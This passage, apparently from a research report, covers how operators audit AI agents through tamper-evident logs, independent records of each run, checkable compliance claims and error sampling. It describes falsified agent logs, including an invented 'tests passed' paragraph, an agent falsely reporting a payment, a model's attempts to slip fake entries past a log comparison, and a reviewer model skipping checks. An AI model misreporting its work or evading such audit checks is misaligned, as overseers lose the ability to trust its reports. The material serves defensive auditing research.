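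If events are encrypted, the operator can also erase one by destroying its key, which makes every copy unreadable, including copies in old backups. But the recorder computes each event's key from a key for its batch, and the batch key from a master secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting only the event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can compute it again. By the same logic, anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key. To erase one event for good, operators have to save the keys they still need separately, then destroy everything from which the unwanted key could be derived.

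Sharif's draft replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier and time and gives a reason for the deletion. The next record still contains the original record's hash, which doesn't match the tombstone, so the tombstone also stores that hash and checking software accepts the broken link. This shows that a record existed, but not that the operator had a good reason to delete it. A wholesaler could hide the approval of the payment by replacing its record with a tombstone and citing privacy. No later hash covers the tombstone's text, so someone could also change the stated reason afterwards.

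Crosby and Wallach's stricter method attaches attributes to entries, such as a date after which the operator may delete them, and includes these attributes in the tree. The operator can then prove that every deleted entry met a rule agreed in advance. This works well for routine deletion after a fixed period, but less well for an unforeseeable request from a supplier.

Someone may also be able to recover erased contents from the hash that remains. Short or predictable data, such as account numbers, can be found by hashing guesses until one matches, although the draft states that nobody can recover the original data from a hash. Adding a long random value to the contents before hashing, and deleting it along with them, prevents this. The time, the tool's name and other details in the event record may still identify a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether their method satisfies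 the law depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone can link the remaining data to a person and how long the operator keeps it. A hash on a public blockchain can't be removed, even if a court orders it.

Including a random value in the hash has its own drawback. If the wholesaler erased the text of the Halden invoice but kept a plain hash, Halden could still show that its own copy of the file matched. If the hash included a random value that the wholesaler has since deleted, strangers can no longer test guesses against it, but Halden can no longer check its original either.

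## Can an intact log still be incomplete or false?

An intact log can still be incomplete or false, because hash chains, changing keys and checkpoints only protect entries after the harness writes them. They let an auditor test whether those entries have since changed (integrity), but not whether the log contains every relevant event (completeness) or whether the entries match what happened (truth).

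Suppose the invoice agent first tried to pay account 2208, the bank's service rejected the request, and the harness recorded only the second attempt, to account 7731. Every entry would be true and unaltered, but the log would be incomplete. If the harness recorded an approval that the clerk never gave, the log would be intact but false. An entry can also accurately record a false statement. If the model ends a run by reporting "payment scheduled" when no payment exists, the harness should still record that message, even though a reader who relied on it would be mistaken.

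Financial auditors already check records for false and missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an international auditing standard that separates "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from "completeness" (the records include every event). Records can fail either test even if nobody alters them afterwards.

### Logs that are false from the start

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain detects a log that is false when the harness writes it. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, an open-source coding agent, and then modified aider to write false logs. In 14 runs, it left the model's reply out of the log. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, which stated that the agent had rerun all the tests and that they passed. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. This is expected from how hashing works, but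 vendors often offer signed logs as audit trails.

The same study also found that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding agents, loses log entries without any interference. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but logs neither the rejected reply nor the request. It does the same when a call has an argument it can't accept. With GPT-5.5 as the model, an unmodified SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its log in 19 of 28 runs. If the invoice agent ran on such a harness, an investigator looking into one payment might never learn that the model had first requested three.

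Such gaps seem to be uncommon in the other products. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs (about 9%) would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent. But a reader can't tell from a log whether it is one of the misleading ones.

None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study kept an independent record to compare the log with. Thirteen had no protected audit record, and the other three had an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. One of those three added a checksum that it computed itself, which has the same weakness as aider's hash chain. The study excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. It also covered only the records each framework keeps, so an operator may have an independent record elsewhere, such as at its bank.

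### What readers notice

To test whether careful reading reveals a false log, Dai and colleagues ran five coding agents on 14 programming tasks, twice each, for at most seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents, and six came from a standard set of programming problems. Three models then read the logs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

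The readers usually identified which software fault the agent had worked on. Claude Sonnet 5 was right for 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro for 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 74%. None of them exceeded 17% with only the final code. Identifying the fault is easier than finding the step where an agent went wrong, so these figures don't contradict the much lower scores for failure attribution. Some answers could also be worked out without the log, since Claude Sonnet 5 reached 64% from the two outside items alone.

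The readers did much worse at noticing changes. The researchers made one change to each of 115 logs by removing, adding or rewriting a message (such as turning a failed test into a passed one). The first two columns of figures below are the study's results, and the last two apply those results to a hypothetical operator with 1,000 logs, 10 of them altered.

| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged | Correct alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
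|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 5 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 5 | 198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 9 | 413 |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 4 | 95 |

Even the most useful reader in the table would miss half of the altered logs, and about ten of every eleven alarms it raised would be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more alterations mainly because it labelled far more logs as altered. About ten percentage points of its false-alarm rate came from placeholders that the researchers' software had inserted to shorten the logs.

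These rates apply to fairly careful edits, and clumsier ones would be easier to catch. The researchers improved their editing program over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick out the altered version when shown it beside the original. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked correctly 61% of the time, so the edits weren't perfect.

In a separate test, two of the models read the falsified aider logs and honest ones, and had to say whether each was a faithful account of the run. Neither model could tell logs with a missing reply from honest logs. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14. The invented paragraph was easier to detect because the log contained no test output to support it. Claude Sonnet 5 rejected all 14 of those logs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 11. The results depended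 heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

The models also overrated their evidence. For each answer, they had to quote the passages they relied on and say whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported each quotation. They claimed such support for 87–96% of their quotations. A mechanical check of who had written each passage found support for 69% (Claude Sonnet 5), 48% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 41% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), even counting tool output that the harness itself had filed. Only 16–22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. So an operator who asks a model to review a log should not also ask it how far to trust the review.

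### Comparing two records of the same run

Even a better reader of the log has only one account of the run. The study's remedy is to have a party or component outside the harness keep its own record of the same events. Any harness has to send requests to a model and act on some outside system, so Dai and colleagues recorded both. One program logged all traffic between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed.

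Software then compared this outside record with the harness's log in both directions:

1. It looked for each message in the outside record and checked whether the log contained it. Anything missing was an omission.
2. It looked for each message in the log and checked whether the outside record contained it. Anything unmatched was an invention or a rewritten text.

The comparison has to run in both directions. If the wholesaler only checked that every payment on the bank's list was in its log, it would find payments missing from the log but not payments that the harness had made up. The comparison matches text exactly and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. It needs a short rule for each log format to split the file into messages, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

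| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs flagged by the second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified aider logs | 28 of 28 | none |
| New logs in five formats, DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions chosen beforehand |
| Three harnesses, GPT-5.5 as the agent's model | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

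The false-alarm result in the second row looks better than it should, because the researchers wrote part of the exemption list after reading those logs. Most of the 37 alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it didn't appear in the recorded traffic. The third row, from November 2026, is the most convincing of the four because the researchers settled every rule and exemption before the first run. The zero there covers only the search for inventions and rewrites. The search for omissions correctly reported gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, where SWE-agent had dropped calls.

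A check that never raises an alarm might be too lenient. To rule this out, the researchers compared each of 199 unaltered logs with the outside record of a different run, and the software flagged every one.

They also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the outside record, and asked it to add a false entry that the comparison would miss. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text. All 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log got past the original check, which tested only whether a sentence had occurred, not how often. In the wholesaler's log, an equivalent false entry would be a second copy of a real approval. The researchers changed one line of the check so that each recorded message could match only once, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered logs from cline, one of the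 coding agents.

A harness could also give the model false information, which would then appear in the recorded traffic as well. The researchers created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The record of model traffic contained the false result, but the record of processes contained the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and there were no false alarms in 14 control runs. For the wholesaler, the nearest equivalent is the bank's own statement of where the money went.

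The study gives good evidence that comparison works better than reading, at least for short programming tasks under one operator. It doesn't show how well the method would work for agents that run for hours across email, databases and websites. Adding the outside record to the log also didn't help the models explain a run. Their scores for naming the fault changed by two points or less in the main test.

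*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) applies a similar principle to safety tests. It scores each run from logged tool calls, access records and snapshots of the environment before and after, rather than relying on the agents' reports of their own work. The checks stay hidden from the agents until the run is over. The tests use simulated services, so a live deployment would need its own source of independent records.

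### What makes a claim checkable

Comparing records can show that two accounts of a run match. Operators usually want to say something broader, such as "a person approves every payment". According to Zhao, nobody can check a claim like this until it specifies four things:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and whether an auditor can obtain them
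- the rule for reaching a verdict

The operator and the auditor should agree on all four before anyone looks at the records, so that neither can adjust the rule to suit the result. A claim like "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. Nian and colleagues proposed policy checks for single actions, and this method extends them to claims about many actions.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period. The claim is *supported* if evidence shows that the records capture every action in scope and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

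### The email example

Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The narrower, checkable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7.

P-7 requires a grant for each of these emails. A grant is a permission issued by an authorization server, a system separate from the agent where a signed-in person approves the request. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and the person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once.

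The auditor needs the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through. Four emails show how these logs can agree or conflict.

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant. The server recorded a person's approval of it, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. | complied |
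| tx-23 | The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email. The server's complete log has no matching grant. | violated P-7 |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm lost the server's log for that hour. | undecidable |
| A fourth email in a set | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails. The gateway shows four from the same account, and the server has no grant for the fourth. | undecidable |

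For tx-23, the approval was supposed to be a check on the agent, but the agent's own software wrote the confirmation. The firm might argue that a person approved the email, since someone did click "confirm". But the draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It requires the agent to obtain a grant from the authorization server before it acts, for example by having the server send a request to an app on the user's phone.

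The draft, by Kasselman and colleagues, describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). An IETF working group had adopted the draft by September 2026, whereas Sharif's proposal for a log format has no such backing. The draft remains unfinished and isn't a standard. Its minimum list of audit fields includes the agent, the user, the tool and the decision but, as Zhao points out, not arguments such as the recipient. For the Halden payment, a log with only those fields would show that the agent had permission to pay somebody, but not which account the permission covered.

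Even a proper grant doesn't show what the person understood when approving it. A clerk who approves 50 payments in a row may have read none of them, and the server would still record 50 valid approvals.

The finding for tx-31 is only "undecidable". No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have contained one, so calling the email a violation could be wrong. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. A firm could still benefit from losing an inconvenient log, because "undecidable" sounds better than "contradicted". The paper raises the question of who should bear the uncertainty in such cases but doesn't answer it.

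The fourth email has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent it by a route that its harness doesn't log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could rule some of these out. The signature on the agent's log doesn't help, because it covers only the three entries in the log.

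On its own, tx-23 contradicts the March claim as a whole. Without tx-23, the firm still couldn't call its claim supported until it had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

### Why a firm's own log can't settle the claim in its favour

Zhao proves that an auditor who reads only the audited party's own records can never correctly return "supported" for a claim that every action complied. The proof assumes that this party may leave actions out of its log but doesn't invent any. It also requires a rule that is never wrong, whatever actually happened. For the firm's emails, it goes like this:

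1. The log lists three emails, each with a valid approval, and the auditor has no other record.
2. In one possible history, the agent sent only these three emails, and the claim is true.
3. In another, it also sent a fourth email without approval and left it out of the log, and the claim is false.
4. The log is the same in both histories, so any fixed rule must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable".

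Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't change this, because they would also be the same in both histories. A longer log doesn't help either, because a log of 12,000 approved emails would look the same if one more had been sent without being logged. The auditor needs an independent record in which the extra email would leave a trace, and needs to know that no email can be sent without leaving one there.

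Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One authenticated email and a complete log of grants with no entry matching that email are enough, however many other emails complied. A firm's own log can therefore help prove a violation, even though it can't rule one out.

The assumption that nobody invents entries is unrealistic, as the modified version of aider shows. Dropping it would only add more histories that fit the same entries, so an auditor still couldn't tell from the log what happened. The demand for a rule that is never wrong matters more. Auditors of company accounts usually work with samples and tolerate small errors, and Zhao leaves both practices aside. If engineers had tested the firm's harness thoroughly and never found a missing entry, those tests, rather than the log, could give an auditor reason to think that the claim was probably true.

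Zhao hasn't tested the method on a real agent, and the records in the example are invented. A useful trial would be to plant known violations in a full set of records, remove some records, and count how often auditors still reached the right verdict.

### When two parties' records conflict

A second record can show that something is wrong without showing who is at fault. If the wholesaler's log contains a request to pay account 7731, while the bank's log contains a request to pay account 2208, either log could be false.

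Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system for disputes like this between computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and gives the other side signed evidence of what it has logged. For the Halden payment, it would work as follows:

1. The wholesaler's computer enters the request in its log and sends it to the bank with a signed fingerprint of that entry.
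2. The bank's computer checks the signature and enters the request in its own log, together with the wholesaler's signed fingerprint.
3. The bank's computer returns a signed fingerprint of its new entry as a receipt.

The bank can't now invent a request to pay 2208, because it would need the wholesaler's signature. If the wholesaler did ask for 2208, it can't later replace the entry with one for 7731 without contradicting the fingerprint the bank holds. An honest party can use the same evidence to defend itself.

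PeerReview also assigns each computer a group of others, called witnesses, to check it. They compare the signed fingerprints to make sure the computer has kept only one log. They also feed the recorded inputs into a correct copy of its software and compare the results with the recorded outputs. A mismatch proves a fault, and anyone can verify the proof. A computer that fails to answer is only "suspected", because the network may be slow, and the witnesses drop that label if it answers later.

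Haeberlen and colleagues prove two guarantees under their assumptions. First, if a fault affects a correct computer, the system will eventually expose a computer involved in the fault, or keep that computer under suspicion for as long as it refuses to answer. This requires that either the computer under examination or at least one of its witnesses is correct. Second, the system never exposes a correct computer.

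Several of PeerReview's limits matter for agents. Replaying the inputs works only if the software always gives the same output for the same input, and a language model usually doesn't. An auditor could perhaps treat the model's replies as recorded inputs and replay only the harness, to check whether it handled them correctly. PeerReview also can't verify that a computer reports the outside world truthfully. In the paper's example, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, and only another source could reveal the error. PeerReview likewise wouldn't detect that a document reader had garbled an account number.

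PeerReview also defines a fault as a departure from the agreed protocol. If the wholesaler's agent sends a properly signed request to pay the wrong account, no computer has violated it. The signed records would establish who asked for what, which is often the main question in a dispute over money, but the wholesaler would still have to find out why its agent chose that account.

### Objections to a second writer

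Whoever keeps the second record has to be trusted too. In the study by Dai and colleagues, one operator controlled the outside record and could have rewritten it. The researchers therefore obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched. This is a good check where it is available, but it covers only the traffic with the model, and some providers agree to store nothing. In the email example, the server and the gateway belong to the same firm as the agent, though other teams run them. That may satisfy the firm's own managers, but a supplier in a dispute would have more reason to trust a record kept by the bank. A second record is useful even if its keeper isn't fully trusted, because two parties would have to falsify their records in the same way.

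The resources needed depend on what the operator wants to check. The outside record in the study needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step. If the wholesaler's logs take up 7 gigabytes a year, an outside record would add between 8 and 20 gigabytes. The core software is only about 230 lines long. Maintaining the rules for each log format and looking into mismatches would probably cost the operator more than the extra storage or the core software. PeerReview's overhead grows faster because, with its full guarantee, the number of messages rises with the square of the number of computers, which limits it to a few hundred computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault removes most of that overhead.

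For many important actions, the second record already exists. The wholesaler's bank keeps a list of payments whether or not an agent made them. The wholesaler mainly has to put a shared identifier on each request so software can match the two lists every night.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A second copy of everything the model received would give intruders another place to find suppliers' bank details. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the verdict depends on, and that access and storage time be limited. Kasselman and colleagues similarly advise services to log an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token itself, since someone who stole a full token might be able to use it. Keeping less data makes the check narrower. If a gateway stores only the sender, recipient, time and attachment fingerprint, its records can reveal a fourth email but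 not a sentence that the harness changed in the transcript. The wholesaler could reasonably accept this for routine payments and keep a full outside copy only for its riskiest tasks.

Finally, a second writer records only what passes through it. Dai and colleagues therefore confined each GPT-5.5 run in the 84-run test to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other connection succeeded. An office agent with a web browser and several accounts would be much harder to confine. Even in the experiment, the comparison didn't check the prompts that the harness wrote, and the outside record held only an exit code for a run's final tool output. One of the two alterations that the comparison missed in that test was in such an output. Zhao similarly accepts that even with all the required records, an auditor can't show that no action bypassed every recorded path.

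Matching records also cannot show that the agent did the right thing, however many there are. If the invoice agent mistakenly books Halden's printing under travel, the model's request, the harness's log and the accounting program's record will all contain "travel", so a comparison in both directions will find no mismatch.

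## How can an operator find corruption that nobody has reported?

To find the Halden invoices booked under travel, someone has to check the ledger against something other than the agent's records, such as a rule, an earlier version, the original invoice or a person's knowledge of what Halden sells. Each check will miss some errors, so the wholesaler will need several.

### Checks that software can run

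The easiest check is a rule that the data must always satisfy. In the wholesaler's ledger, debits must equal credits, payments must add up to the total on the bank statement, and no supplier's invoice number may appear twice. Software can test every row each night. These rules catch a missing payment, a duplicate, or €4,180 entered as €4,810. They miss two errors that cancel out, and they miss a payment recorded under the wrong cost heading, because moving an amount from printing to travel leaves the checked totals unchanged. The wholesaler could add a rule that Halden's invoices belong under printing, but only after someone has thought of that error.

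Software can also compare a file with the version from before the agent's edit. If the clerk asked for one new row and the comparison shows a new row plus a changed amount in March, the March change is almost certainly damage. The comparison is a good defence against the stray deletions and rewrites that DELEGATE-52 measured. It can't show whether the new row is right, and it helps less when the agent was supposed to change most of the file, since the list of differences may be as long as the document.

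In independent recomputation, a second system reads the original PDF and chooses a heading without seeing the first answer. A person then checks only the rows where the two disagree. If each system were wrong on one row in 500 and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only one row in 250,000. But errors are often related. Two systems that read the same bad note in memory will both choose travel, so the second system should have no access to the agent's notes.

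Similar models also make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Combining different systems can still help a lot. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and pooling the systems' output would also pool their false alarms.

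All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. To find omissions in a ledger, the wholesaler needs an outside list of what should be there, such as each supplier's monthly statement.

An operator can also check for corruption by having an agent make an edit to a copy of the operator's own files and then undo it, as in DELEGATE-52. The wholesaler could have the agent split and re-merge a copy of its ledger, then compare the result with the original, so nobody would have to prepare a correct answer in advance. The method only works for reversible edits, and it misses errors that were already in the file, such as a row wrongly filed under travel.

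### Planting errors to test the checks

A check that never raises an alarm may be broken. In the assistant that Wu studied, 67 checks had run no code for months and reported success every time. The operators found out when they broke a rule to test a new check and nothing happened.

The wholesaler could plant 20 wrong headings in a copy of the ledger, keep a private list of them, and count how many its checks find. Suppose the checks find 12 of the 20, along with six real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the six are about 60% of the total, so about four more remain. But real errors are often harder to find, because people tend to plant errors that they already know how to look for. Even if the checks found all 20, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that they catch at least 86% of errors like the planted ones.

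### How many rows should a person read?

Random sampling doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the type of error, as long as the reader recognises it. If a share p of the rows is wrong and the reader recognises a share d of the errors, the chance of finding none in n rows is (1 − pd)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to fall to 5%, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd), rounded up.

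| Share of rows that are wrong | Reader recognises every error | Half of them | A third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 898 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,995 | 4,493 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 8,986 |

The invoice agent gets 0.2% of its rows wrong, so even a reader who missed no errors would need to read about seven and a half days of its output.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a reader who catches every error checks 299 of the 12,000 rows from the first 60 days and finds none, almost 120 rows could still be wrong. If the reader catches only half the errors, about twice as many could be wrong.

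The formula assumes that the wholesaler draws rows at random from the whole ledger. When errors cluster by supplier, sampling from each supplier can be far more efficient. Suppose a bad note in memory affects only Halden, which accounts for one row in 200. A random sample needs 598 rows for a 95% chance of including one from Halden. If the wholesaler has 150 suppliers and reads one recent row from each, those 150 rows are certain to include one from Halden. Sampling by supplier works less well for isolated errors, so it makes sense to do some of both.

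### How well do people catch errors?

The lower recognition rates in the table are realistic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that in controlled trials of scientific peer review, reviewers caught between a quarter and a third of the errors inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each supervise a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

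In one task, which resembled the wholesaler's work, the code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. An instruction to "compare the heading with what the supplier sells" is therefore likely to work better than "check this row".

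The human catch rate varied with the task and with self-rated programming skill. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another. Advanced programmers fixed 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Trust seems to return quickly after an error. When a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is only suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the improvement is still a reason to tell reviewers which planted errors they missed.

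The evidence on volume is weaker because the experiment didn't vary how much work each person had to review. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. At 10.8 minutes each, 200 rows would take 36 hours to review, so nobody could check a day's rows that carefully in a day.

Better displays may not help operators find errors more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies at Microsoft Research. People missed small but important errors when they read an agent's steps in order. With a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

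AI reviewers can also miss errors because they trust a stated error rate that is too low. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The prompt also put a price on each check, and a full check wouldn't have been worth the price if the rate had been 3%. Instructing the model to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

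### Lessons from faulty processors

Operators of large data centres already deal with corruption that raises no alarm. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), a paper from Google, describes processor cores that passed the manufacturer's tests but sometimes calculate wrongly, with no other symptom. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips at Google silently corrupts data. In tests on known bad processors, the median rate was about one wrong result per 1,200 hours, so a short test would usually find nothing.

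Testing is essential, but it found fewer than half of the defective machines of one widely used type at Google:

| How Google found the machine | Share |
|---|---|
| Tests before use | 12% |
| Tests after the machine entered service | 29% |
| Following up warning signs and suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into important software | 10% |

The table includes machines that crashed as well as those that silently gave wrong answers. Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed.

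Meta uses Fleetscanner to test machines while they are out of production and Ripple to test them while they work. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) reports that in 15 days, Ripple could find 70% of the corruption that Fleetscanner might take six months to find. Only Fleetscanner could detect the remaining 30%.

A test can also miss a defective chip if it uses the wrong data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that standard tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at ByteDance. Many of these GPUs failed only on particular data, so the researchers' system repeats the exact work that went wrong.

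The wholesaler can copy much of this. Before any change of model, it can test the agent on old invoices whose correct entries an accountant has confirmed. It can also mix these invoices into the agent's daily work. Real invoices with awkward layouts make better tests than tidy invented ones. Google's figures also suggest following up small oddities, such as an unusual number of retries, even when nobody has found a wrong row.

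The comparison fails in two ways. A calculation has one right answer, which any healthy processor will reproduce, but an invoice for printed tote bags could reasonably be recorded under printing or marketing. A data centre can also remove the one chip in a thousand that is faulty, but if a model tends to misread a certain invoice layout, replacing one copy with another doesn't help, because every copy has the same weakness.

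### Before, during or after the run

The checks so far mostly examine finished work. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) measures how much an automated auditor can catch earlier. The benchmark scores 72 methods, from simple rules to language models, on 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The evidence grows with each stage. Zhao explains in the work on auditable claims that a configuration can show what an agent is able to do, but finding out what it did requires the record of a run.

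Before a run, an operator can check whether the agent has tools that its task doesn't require, such as a tool that lets an invoice agent delete suppliers. Methods for detecting these tools are only slightly better than flagging every tool. Measured by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a perfect score of 1, flagging every tool scores 0.601, a set of simple rules scores 0.654, and the best language model scores 0.695.

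During a run, the methods try to predict failure from the steps so far, and a score of 0.5 is again chance. A method that used the links between steps scored 0.742 a quarter of the way through programming tasks. In a separate analysis, a formula that used only the size of the run scored 0.794, because failed runs in that collection tended to be shorter. On customer-service tasks, no method reached the benchmark's threshold of 0.70 at any stage. An operator couldn't directly apply a "quarter of the way" result, because the length of a run isn't known in advance.

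After a run fails, a model can look for the step that caused the failure. On 126 failed runs from Who&When, GPT-5.5 found that step 45% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. In additional tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45–50%. These results are much better than GPT-4o's in 2025, but they apply only to runs already known to have failed.

Zhao and colleagues found serious problems in their own labels. In one of the six sources of configurations, the tool that the task needed always came first in the list. Without using the tools' names, a rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms. In another source, a tool was labelled unnecessary if the agent hadn't used it in one recorded run, but an agent may need a refund tool even if nobody asks for a refund during that run.

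They also planted faults in real runs, but didn't count any of the results as evidence about the methods. In one set, the edit left a mark that a simple check could detect every time, and they couldn't establish that a second set was sound. The wholesaler should look for similar marks in its own tests. If all 20 planted errors have the same timestamp, its checks may be detecting the timestamp rather than the errors.

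### Is the checking worth the time?

If checking a row against its invoice takes a minute, reading all 200 rows takes 200 minutes a day, and the reader finds an average of 0.4 errors, or one per 500 minutes. This is worthwhile only if an error found later would take at least 500 minutes longer to correct than one found now. If the reader recognises only half the errors, the figure rises to 1,000 minutes.

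Lijo gives a general version of this calculation. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, R the cost of repairing it now and c the cost if it gets through. Checking pays only if the error rate is above

κ / (c − R).

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Most wrong cost headings wouldn't take eight hours to sort out, so the wholesaler shouldn't read every row to catch them. But a payment to a wrong account could cost far more. The wholesaler could sensibly have a person check every payment to a new account and a sample of the other rows, and run the software rules on everything.

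Checking can use up much of the time that delegation saves. Lijo reanalysed GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If an expert reviewed every draft, the work would be only 3.7 times faster even if the drafts were instant and never needed changes. For GPT-5, the speedup ranged from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how much of the rejected work the expert had to redo. Experts will have to redo less of newer models' work, but the upper limit will stay about the same unless review gets faster.

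Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%.

Before skipping review, the operator also has to show that the error rate is low enough. By the sampling formula, this takes about 3/q correct items in a row for an error rate of q, or 352 for Lijo's threshold of 0.85%. The count applies to one kind of task, and restarting it after a change of model would be prudent.

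### What an operator can track

An article on the blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate of silent corruption "a contradiction in terms", since nobody can count errors that remain hidden. An operator can still track three related measures.

For real errors, the average time to discovery is misleading because it leaves out errors that nobody has found yet. The average may even rise when checking improves, because people begin to find old errors. Planted errors avoid this problem, since the operator knows when it planted each one and can count those that nobody has found after 30 days.

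For each fault, the operator should also record who or what discovered it. Wu recommends including this in every incident report, along with how long the failure went unnoticed. If suppliers and customers find most of the wholesaler's errors, its own checks aren't catching much, however many of them pass.

The share of planted errors caught is most useful when the operator breaks it down by type of error and by check. An overall figure of 80% could mean that the checks catch every wrong amount and miss every wrong heading.

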